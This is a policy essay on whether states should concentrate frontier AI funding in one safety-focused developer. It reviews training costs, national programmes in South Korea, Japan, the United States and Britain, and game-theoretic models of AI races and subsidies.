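# Should States Concentrate Frontier AI Support in One Developer?

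## What does it mean for a state to back one AI developer?

A state backs an AI developer when it gives the firm money, computing power, contracts or political help on terms the market would not offer. States have long done this for makers of aircraft, computers and chips, mostly for jobs, exports or military strength. A national champion is a firm that a state favours over others in pursuit of a national goal, at home or abroad. That goal could also be safety. A government that fears severe harm from advanced AI could give most of its support to one developer that promises to be careful.

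Under concentrated support, a state gives most or all of its support to one AI developer but leaves rivals free to operate. The intended recipient is a safety-focused developer, meaning one that says preventing severe harm from AI is one of its main purposes and that it makes sacrifices for that purpose. Evidence is needed to judge whether these claims are true.

### Why there are few frontier developers

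A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Training a model means running huge quantities of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. To give firms a definition they can check for themselves, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Any fixed threshold will become outdated as chips get cheaper, and the California Department of Technology must reassess the definition by January 2027 and every year after that, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

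The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, keeps the same line but adds tiers by spending. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the heaviest duties would fall on developers with revenues above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months. Congress was moving slowly on AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

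Few organisations can afford to train a frontier AI model. Training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, cost about $50,000. GPT-3 cost $2.1 million and GPT-4 $41 million, by the estimates in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if that trend continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

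Even these figures leave out most of the cost, because the final training run follows a long and expensive search for methods that work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final training runs for the models it released. The shares were about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers.

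Spending has since risen again. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate, a public grant of $1 billion would last about nine days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. At the end of 2025, each had access to computing power equal to between 0.6 million and 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies.

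Following costs less than leading because a follower can skip experiments the leaders have already paid for. How much less is unclear; Denain and Wu found the pattern they expected at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) concludes from the lower cost that a determined state with no frontier developer of its own can always build last year's model, though that model may lag behind the systems its adversaries deploy.

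### Which harms "safety" refers to

The case for backing a safety-focused developer rests on three kinds of severe harm, though people also use "AI safety" for concerns such as privacy and the fair treatment of job applicants. The first is loss of control, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developer or users and evades their attempts to stop it. The second is misuse, as when someone uses a model to make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. The third is theft of a model's weights, which lets whoever copies them run the model without the developer's safeguards.

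California law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The law treats theft of model weights separately, and developers must report it only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. That seems the better rule for a state deciding whom to protect, because a theft that hasn't hurt anyone yet may already have put the model in a hostile government's hands.

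### The instruments of support

Governments have at least eight ways to help a developer, and they can combine them.

- Grants: the state pays for research or construction and asks for no repayment.
- Computing power: the state builds or rents data centres and gives the developer time on them.
- Purchase contracts: a public agency commits itself to buying the developer's services, which brings steady revenue. A careful buyer also keeps a second source, a rival supplier that it keeps in business so as not to depend on one.
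- Equity: the state takes shares, and with them a part of the gains and losses and perhaps a vote.
- Loan guarantees: the state promises lenders that it will repay them if the developer cannot, so the developer borrows more cheaply.
- Export promotion: ministers and trade officials help to sell the developer's products abroad.
- Access to secret data: the state lets vetted staff train or test models on classified material that rivals never see.
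- Security help: intelligence and cyber agencies help the developer to keep spies away from its weights.

The amount of money a state provides can be a poor measure of how much its support helps a developer. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby argued that a government stake would signal to the market that Washington backed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and would make sure contracts followed. On this reading, the shares matter less than the expectation of further government support that they create.

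None of these instruments has to favour one firm, though. In *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, Moon (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman had floated the idea of the government holding 5% of each leading AI company. On security, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project* (2024), a research note on merging all Western work on human-level AI, points out that the US government could provide strong protection to several projects or require them to have it.

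### From equal treatment to an exclusive project

The same budget can therefore produce very different industries, depending on who may receive it and what happens to everyone else.

| Arrangement | Who receives support | What the other developers may do |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Every developer that meets the same conditions | Apply on the same terms |
| Tournament | Several at the start, fewer after each review | Carry on at their own expense once the state drops them |
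| Consortium | A body through which rival firms, often with public money, do agreed work together | Compete on everything outside the agreed work |
| Concentrated support | One developer, which gets most or all of it | Carry on without public help |
| Exclusive project | One project | No frontier development, because the state has absorbed or barred them |

Actual programmes will often fall between two rows of the table. A government might spread its grants widely but give classified data to only one firm, and after a few years the data could turn out to be the more valuable support. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a US-led partnership of allied states and companies, which belongs towards the bottom of the table.

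Ownership is a separate matter. A state could own one developer and leave its competitors alone, or it could bar all developers but one and leave that one in private hands. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI*, responds to two economists, Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who argued for nationalising parts of the industry because AI, like nuclear technology, has both civil and catastrophic uses. He grants that their argument has some force for the most capable models but very little for chips or applications. Even for those models, he expects state ownership to produce AI that may be safer but would very likely arrive later and be less capable.

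### Influence without ownership

A government can influence how a developer behaves without buying it. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how the United States could gain control over its AI companies by adding policy levers as its security worries grow. The mild levers include reporting duties and officials stationed inside the companies. Stronger ones include board seats, security clearances for researchers, permits for large training runs, and a "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions. The essay treats full public ownership as a last resort because some of the companies are worth more than a trillion dollars, their AI laboratories are tightly bound up with the rest of the business, and officials would fear losing the country's technological lead. One of the writers concluded, in a reply to a reader, that owning frontier AI is not the same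 as controlling it.

The label "soft nationalisation" covers a wide range of arrangements. A one-off contract or a duty to report accidents is ordinary government business, and calling either one a kind of nationalisation makes it sound more drastic than it is. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* uses "soft" for equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, and rejects them along with outright ownership because it holds that both replace competition with central planning. But a state can also gain influence over a developer without owning a stake or passing a law. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release and gave it only to selected partners responsible for critical software. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs*, Anthropic thereby conceded the main premise behind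 state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

A state considering whether to back one developer can use some tools only on firms that agree to them, and others on all developers. Contract terms, board seats and grant conditions bind only the firm that accepts them. Permits and reporting duties rest on law, so a legislature can apply them to everyone. Common rules are safety requirements that bind every frontier developer, whether or not it receives support. A government that relies on grant conditions will have the most influence over the developer it supports, which, if the government chose well, is the one that least needed that influence.

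### One subsidy and three developers

An argument for an exclusive project may give no support to paying one developer, because only the exclusive project stops the other developers.

Suppose a country has three frontier developers, A, B and C. A is careful and has a 1% chance of causing a severe accident in a given year. B and C are less careful and each have a 3% chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), where a, b and c are the risks from A, B and C. The figures are invented, but the formula holds for any others.

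| Case | A | B | C | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 1% | 3% | 3% | 6.9% |
| A subsidy halves A's risk | 0.5% | 3% | 3% | 6.4% |
| The same subsidy, but B and C hurry to keep up | 0.5% | 4% | 4% | 8.3% |
| Common rules, no subsidy | 1% | 2% | 2% | 4.9% |
| Exclusive project under A | 1% | none | none | 1.0% |

Even if the subsidy achieves everything its supporters want at A, the country is barely safer, because most of the danger is outside A. To reduce that danger, the subsidy must change what B and C do. It might draw away their customers and staff, or pay for safety methods that they then adopt. It could also deprive them of scarce inputs, such as chips or electricity, but they would have other sources. Epoch AI estimates that much of the world's AI computing power was outside the leading developers at the end of 2025.

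The last row shows the exclusive project in its best light, because it assumes that the ban works, that no foreign developer matters, and that A stays as careful with no competitors as it was with two. Forethought gives reasons to doubt the last assumption. Rivals have the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice, and competition gives each developer some reason to show that its systems are safe. In the example, A's own risk would have to rise about sevenfold before the exclusive project lost its advantage on accidents. An exclusive project also concentrates power. Forethought's best guess, which it holds with great uncertainty, is that a single Western project would do more harm than good for this reason. Concentrated support still carries some of that danger, though less because the rivals survive, and it gives up most of the gain in the last row.

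### What a government has to weigh

Four considerations bear on the choice. The first is safety, which depends on whether public money would make the recipient's models less dangerous and whether the recipient accounts for enough of the total danger for that to matter. The second is coordination with other developers, since favouring a leader might reduce racing or provoke more of it. Racing means cutting safety effort or testing time to reach a capability before a rival. The third is regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the firm it oversees. A government that has committed its money, secrets and reputation to one developer has reasons to go easy on it. The fourth is complacency, which may develop if the recipient has a soft budget constraint, the economists' term for a well-founded expectation that the state will cover its losses.

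## How do governments choose AI developers to support today?

South Korea, Japan, the United States and Britain all support domestic AI developers. They mostly look for firms that promise technical independence, exports or useful products, but differ widely in how many they back. Korea's programme is the most worth studying because its science ministry has published detailed scores and is now moving from supporting several recipients towards one much larger effort.

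| Programme | Who receives support | Public support | What the state looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea's model contest | Five consortia in 2025, three since August 2026 | 200 billion won at the start, later about 40 billion won of computing power per team and round | Original technology, test results, expert and user ratings |
| Korea's frontier project | Not yet chosen | About 4.6 trillion won in 2027 | Criteria still open |
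| Japan's Noetra | One company with 44 investors | About 1 trillion yen earmarked over five years | A Japanese model for robots and machines |
| US export programme | 33 packages from groups of firms | Help with sales, finance and licences | Complete American systems that fit US foreign and security policy |
| British procurement scheme | Start-ups and small firms | £180 million for contracts | Solutions to particular problems in the public sector |

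### Korea's contest

In August 2025 Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT chose five consortia to build foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other firms can adapt. Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research led them. The consortia compete with each other, and those that survive a review get more support. The initial support is worth 200 billion won (about $150 million) in data, computing power and other help, according to the Korea Times article *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*. The ministry praised the five for building models from scratch and for letting other companies use the results commercially. Kakao and KT, two well-known technology firms, applied unsuccessfully.

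Two of the contestants, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, had also won a separate tender to provide the project's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train their models. The government lent GPUs to the other three teams.

The first cut came in January 2026. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, counted for 40 points out of 100. A panel of ten outside experts gave up to 35, and 49 professional users gave up to 25. LG led in all three parts and scored 90.2 against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. NC AI was eliminated, and the ministry disqualified Naver Cloud for breaking the rule on original technology. Naver had used openly available components for video and audio, and the ministry found that it had not retrained them from scratch. Naver accepted the decision and declined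 to reapply. The ministry gave the vacant place to Motif Technologies, a small research company.

Motif then built the model with the best test results but was eliminated. Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026) reported that the model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, ahead of Upstage with 37, SK Telecom with 35 and LG with 31. The ministry at first withheld the teams' evaluation scores, then released them nine days later, after Motif had asked for them and the other teams had agreed. The first four columns of figures in the table come from *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026). The last column excludes the users' ratings.

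| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total | Total without users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 | 51.5 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 | 51.8 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 | 50.1 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 | 51.7 |

The users' ratings appear to have been decisive, although Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung told reporters that no single part of the evaluation was. Without them, Motif would have come second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage, and LG would have been eliminated. There is nothing improper in that, since the ministry wanted models that people would use. But when candidates are this close, the choice of "national" developers can depend heavily on the weights in the formula.

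Safety had little chance of affecting the result. It was one part of a 15-point benchmark by the National Information Society Agency, a public body. The benchmark also tested reliability, command of Korean and fit with the Korean context. SK Telecom came first on it with 13.4 points, and Motif's figures imply a score of 12.7. Even if safety accounted for that entire 0.7-point gap, closing it would not have moved Motif into third place, which it missed by 3.2 points.

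The experts could reward safety as well. They credited LG with clear attention to safe and trustworthy AI, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). This earned LG few points, if any, because its expert score was only 0.2 above SK Telecom's. A benchmark of this kind measures how a finished model answers questions. A government that feared loss of control or theft of weights would also need to know how the developer secures its computers, what it tests before release, and whether test results have ever led it to delay a product.

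The ministry drew up the August criteria in repeated talks with the teams and said none of them had objected to the final version. It is now settling the criteria for the next review with the three remaining teams. Consulting the teams is reasonable in a contest over usefulness, because firms need to know what to aim for. It would be harder to defend in a contest over safety, because the candidates would be helping to set the standards for judging their own conduct.

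Some people also suspected that one firm had tuned its model to the test. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, the company behind the index, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

### How much computing power the winners get

Each of the three teams that survived the August cut was awarded about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, up from 768. An official valued this at roughly 40 billion won per team, the cost of renting the chips for six months, or 120 billion won for all three, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. The total is about $89 million, less than Anthropic spent on computing in an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

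The programme's target was a model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. In mid-August the leading American models scored between 61 and 63 on the Artificial Analysis index, so a Korean team would have needed more than 57, by Money Today's calculation. The ministry had just eliminated Motif, which scored 47, even though the remaining teams were further from the target.

A firm that loses the contest can still receive public money. In late August the government picked consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT to run a chatbot service for the whole population, using Korean models. Kakao and KT were the two well-known firms that the ministry had turned down a year earlier. The government set aside 250 billion won for the service in its 2027 budget proposal, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*.

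### Korea's move towards a single project

On the day of the August cut, the ministry indicated that it was considering dropping the contest format and concentrating its support on a single entity. Doubts about the format had begun in April, when Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview. Ryu later said that the ministry had consulted companies and experts until mid-June, and that all sides had told it the model had changed the scale of the competition. In the interview by 이 (2026), in *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*, he said that the existing contest was too small to respond to that change.

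The result is a separate Frontier AI project, which would use equity instead of the grants used in the contest. The October outline called for the state to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion), with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion for training data. Participating companies would have to bring in matching private money. In *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), Ryu describes the choice as one between giving more chips to competing firms and pooling everything to close the gap. The firms in the contest told him that competing at the frontier would require pooling. They also stood to benefit from it, so their advice isn't strong evidence that it works.

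Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with America's richest companies and set the level of China's top models as the goal, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. The sums support his judgment, since the state's share would pay for about a month of Anthropic's computing.

The project's structure is still uncertain. The ministry has discussed a special purpose company, a firm set up for this one task, in which several developers might join an "anchor" firm. That arrangement would be a consortium. If one existing developer instead received the investment and ran the project alone, Korea would have fully concentrated its support in one developer. Start-ups and firms from outside the contest may apply, and the ministry has not decided what advantage, if any, to give the contest's finalists.

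Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament on 23 October that the ministry had first considered giving the frontier work only to the contest's two eventual winners. But the new project would supply more than 10,000 GPUs, compared with about 1,000 for each contestant, and the ministry feared accusations of favouritism. It therefore switched to an open call and to equity, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*.

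The open call partly addresses that criticism, because it lets outsiders compete. Government equity addresses it less well. The ministry holds shares so that the public can receive part of the returns, which is a fair reason, but a government that owns part of a company also gains when that company wins contracts and loses when a regulator delays its products.

Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, was not satisfied either. By his figures, the project would combine 5 trillion won of public money with 11 trillion of private investment, and he warned that a company with so much capital could become a monopoly privilege for a particular group. He also asked whether the government would press firms to contribute, and why it had not handed over the draft budget or the document that started the project. Bae replied that the ministry had submitted every official record, though it had kept no minutes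 of some meetings. He said the finance authorities opposed releasing the draft, but Park's office could inspect it. That is little documentation for a project of this size, and it would make it hard for outsiders to check later why the state chose one firm over another.

South Korea's parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. Of the 9.4 trillion won for the ministry's AI programmes, 4.6 trillion is for GPUs, data and staff to start work on a top-level national model, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. Some in the industry worried that officials seeking quick results would concentrate the money on large firms and institutes. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wanted the state to become the first customer of Korean AI companies and to build fewer services itself.

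The contest is continuing in parallel, but more slowly than planned. Officials had spoken of naming the two finalists by the end of 2026, but the ministry now expects to finish the evaluation in mid-February 2027. It hopes to choose the recipients of the frontier investment as early as that month. Ryu has called the whole programme a game with a moving target and has admitted that changing plans puts the firms' trust at risk. He also said that the contest had stigmatised those it eliminated.

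### Japan's shared company

Japan has gone straight to backing a single company, Noetra, which is led by SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda. Noetra intends to build a Japanese foundation model for robots, vehicles and factories. Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* lists 44 investors, including carmakers, steelmakers, banks, insurers and several AI companies, such as Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. The member firms and a public research institute have lent Noetra much of its research staff, as Japan's computer makers did for a state project in the 1980s.

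Noetra is therefore hard to classify as either a consortium or concentrated support. Public money would go to one developer, but its owners are firms that otherwise compete and can keep building their own models. Japan is not holding a contest between rival teams first, so it avoids spreading its chips thinly in the early rounds, but it also gives up the kind of comparison from which Korea learned how far its candidates differed.

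The amount of public money is not settled. SiliconANGLE's *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI for robots* (April 2026) reported that a state agency, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization, had earmarked about 1 trillion yen ($6.28 billion) over five years. The agency could still pay out less than it earmarked, or pay in stages. The companies' launch announcement describes the private investors and the plans in some detail but doesn't mention public funding.

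Noetra plans to start work on a model for reasoning and Japanese text in the fiscal year to March 2027. A model that handles text, images, video and sound would follow by fiscal 2028, and one that understands the physical world by fiscal 2030. Noetra will begin on rented Japanese computers. Its own data centre, with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, should open in June 2028. That is nearly three times as many GPUs as Korea plans to buy, but Korea wants to start using its chips much sooner. The announcement includes a promise of "trusted AI infrastructure" but no safety conditions.

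### Export help in the United States

The United States has the strongest developers and spreads this kind of help the most widely. Its American AI Exports Program, which a presidential order set up in July 2025, invites groups of firms to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data, models, security and applications. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). On 16 November it selected 33 packages, led by many different firms.

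Selected packages may get help from American officials in dealing with foreign governments, access to federal financing, and faster decisions on export licences. The faster decisions could be especially valuable because a seller of advanced chips can't deliver them without a licence. None of this support is a grant for building models.

The press called the companies "national champions". Before the announcement, Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the government would name more than two dozen companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. The label fits competition between America and China, but it means very little within America because the government planned to promote both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are direct rivals. Anthropic was also on the list while in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, so support from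 one part of the government doesn't imply support from all of it.

The Commerce Department says it aims to promote export-ready systems while keeping them consistent with national security and foreign policy. It could perhaps consider a developer's safety record during the security review, but it does not list that record among its criteria for supporting a package.

### Small contracts in Britain

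Britain's Sovereign AI programme works on a far smaller scale. Its £180 million procurement scheme makes the government an early customer of British start-ups, which develop technology for a particular public need and keep the intellectual property. This is close to what Ko recommended for Korea. Ministers announced the first two contracts, worth £5.1 million in total, on 2 December 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

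Neither winner trains frontier models. Doubleword will receive £2 million over 18 months to run openly available models on British computers, and it aims to halve the cost of each unit of output. Arondite gets £3.1 million to help the Ministry of Defence connect AI systems, including models from a wide range of suppliers that the ministry can swap without replacing the underlying systems. The Arondite contract gives Britain a practical way to change supplier, which a state with one favoured developer would lack. For a country that has to buy its most capable models, that ability may be worth more than a small stake in any one supplier.

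### Whether anyone chooses by safety record

None of these four governments concentrates support in one developer on the basis of its safety record. Japan comes closest to concentration, and Korea may soon follow, but in both countries the case for it is scale and independence from foreign suppliers. The United States is the only one of the four whose programme includes the leading frontier developers, and it supports competing developers at the same time. Evidence on how backing a single safety-focused developer might turn out therefore has to come from other industries or from theory.

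Korea showed that a government can enforce a strict condition on the firms it supports. The ministry disqualified Naver, one of the country's best-known technology companies, for breaking its rule on original technology, and no score could have made up for the breach. The ministry could write a similar rule for safety, such as taking chips away from any team that fails a security inspection. So far it has used a strict rule only for independence, while safety counts for a share of 15 points in the scoring.

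The episode that changed Korean policy had much to do with safety, since it involved Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from general release. Korean officials concluded that they needed a far more capable model of their own, and within five months they proposed spending trillions of won on one.

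## Would backing one safety-focused developer reduce the danger?

The safety argument for concentrated support rests on four premises:

- Rivalry leaves developers less time and computing power for safety work.
- A developer with a larger lead can afford more of that work.
- Public support can create such a lead or widen it.
- The supported developer will spend the lead on safety.

The last premise depends on how well a state can choose and supervise the developer it backs. Researchers have examined the other premises mostly through mathematical models of races. These models show which assumptions a conclusion needs, but the percentages they produce are only as reliable as their inputs.

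### Does rivalry shorten safety work?

Building a powerful AI system without regard for safety is faster and easier than building a safe one, so a race rewards developers who skip the precautions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes this argument and adds that a race draws money and staff away from safety research. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model such a race in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Firms in the model divide their resources between reaching AGI sooner and making it safer, and the more firms there are, the more each one devotes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another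 firm, so it may as well try to win.

There is little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between a Safe move of one step and an Unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference.

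They looked for other patterns only after that. Players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it. Players who were ahead tended to choose it less often, but that effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The results are a reason to run another experiment, preferably one in which a reckless player can ruin both players, because in this one the setback hit only the player who had taken the risks.

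Competition can also push developers towards safety. Forethought suggests that rivals may watch each other for malpractice, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the effect of customer demand. In its model, firms that build products on another company's AI bear costs when it fails, so they pay more for safer AI, and competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. But this competition is among the developer's customers, not between rival developers. The customers also pay only to avoid failures that cost them money, which might not include the AI helping a stranger make a biological weapon.

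Firms may also move too slowly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that competition leads to premature release when being first is very profitable, but that firms sometimes wait to learn from a rival's experience.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government help. In their model, safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible once the best AI system gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, the leader instead advances a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can be stable.

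The industry may be in that middle range. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to pace frontier development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. If several leaders would slow down provided the others did too, a state might achieve more by helping them trust one another than by making one of them stronger.

### How much safety a lead can buy

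*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard account of why a lead matters. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

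A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams can see each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, capped at 1.

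If the leader has a capability of 1.0, the runner-up has 0.8, and the enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. The runner-up then gains nothing by overtaking. It would have to lower its own safety level to just below 0.2, so winning would be worth just under 0.2, while standing aside is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the runner-up could overtake with a level just below 0.4, which beats the 0.3 it would get by standing aside. The size of the lead therefore limits how careful the leader can be.

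Now let a state add to one team's capability. These figures are invented, but they follow the model's formula.

| Who gets the subsidy | Leader's original rival then has | Original leader then has | Gap | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Leader, 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Runner-up, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
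| Runner-up, 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Runner-up, 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Runner-up, 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |

The same small subsidy cuts the risk by a third if it goes to the leader and raises it by a third if it goes to the runner-up. Backing the runner-up reduces the risk only if the subsidy is more than twice the original gap, because it must first catch up and then get further ahead than the old leader was. To bring the risk down to 40%, the state has to spend five times as much on the runner-up as on the leader.

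This is awkward for a government whose preferred developer is a close second. Countries such as Korea and Japan, whose developers are far behind, have a different problem. Supporting those developers probably does little to worsen the race at the front, since only the gap between the top two matters in the model, but it doesn't make the race any safer either.

The number of teams also matters. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the same enmity, the average chance of disaster rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five. With more teams, the gap between the best two is typically smaller.

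Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Two teams that knew nothing about their own or each other's strength would take full precautions under these settings. Fudenberg and Koh reached the opposite conclusion about secrecy. When firms can hide their progress for longer, restraint is harder to sustain because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, so they use information only to judge how hard they must race, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and react. Real developers release models every few months, which is closer to the second situation. Giving one of them secret data and shielding its work from view could therefore make its rivals more nervous.

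### Why a modest subsidy can backfire

Armstrong's teams differ only in capability, so none of them is safety-focused. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) is closer to the proposal because its developers differ in their attitude to danger and some get cheaper computing power. Each developer splits its computing power between performance and safety, and its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Better performance may make safety harder to achieve. The researchers solved the model by computer and checked their claims at many settings, but did not prove them in general.

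A large enough subsidy to one developer reduces the danger. As its computing power becomes almost free, the others can no longer compete, so it can turn its resources to safety, and the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%. Smaller subsidies, however, can make safety worse. The result for large subsidies also assumes a prize of fixed size. Real developers earn more from better models, which would give the subsidized developer a reason to keep improving its models even after its rivals had given up.

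If a subsidy only halves one developer's computing costs, whether it reduces the danger depends on who receives it. When higher performance makes safety much more expensive, subsidizing the more productive developer is better than subsidizing its rival. When it makes safety even more expensive than that, subsidizing neither is best.

The results for a safety-conscious developer are less encouraging. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is hard to achieve. Subsidising it is the better choice if its rival thinks safety is almost trivial, but if the rival is only somewhat less worried, the subsidy often reduces safety overall. The first result also assumes that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If every developer can cause one, which seems more realistic for accidents and stolen weights, subsidising the safety-conscious developer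 is not always the better choice, even when its rival is far less worried.

They also tried defining the safety-conscious developer as the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. Under many settings, it was then better to subsidise the less careful developer, because it cuts corners to catch up when it falls behind, while the safety-conscious one mostly does not.

This can happen under Armstrong's rules. Take the same leader, at 1.0, and runner-up, at 0.8, but suppose the leader always insists on complete safety. The leader then scores zero and loses. The runner-up can win with a safety level just under 0.8, so the risk is about 20%, far below the 60% of an ordinary race. If the state gives the careful developer a subsidy of 0.1, the runner-up still wins, but it has to cut its safety to just under 0.7, and the risk rises to 30%. With a subsidy of 0.2, the risk is 40%. The danger disappears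 only when the subsidy reaches about 0.3, because winning is then no better for the runner-up than standing aside. The state therefore has to pay for the whole lead, since a smaller subsidy leaves the risk higher than no subsidy would.

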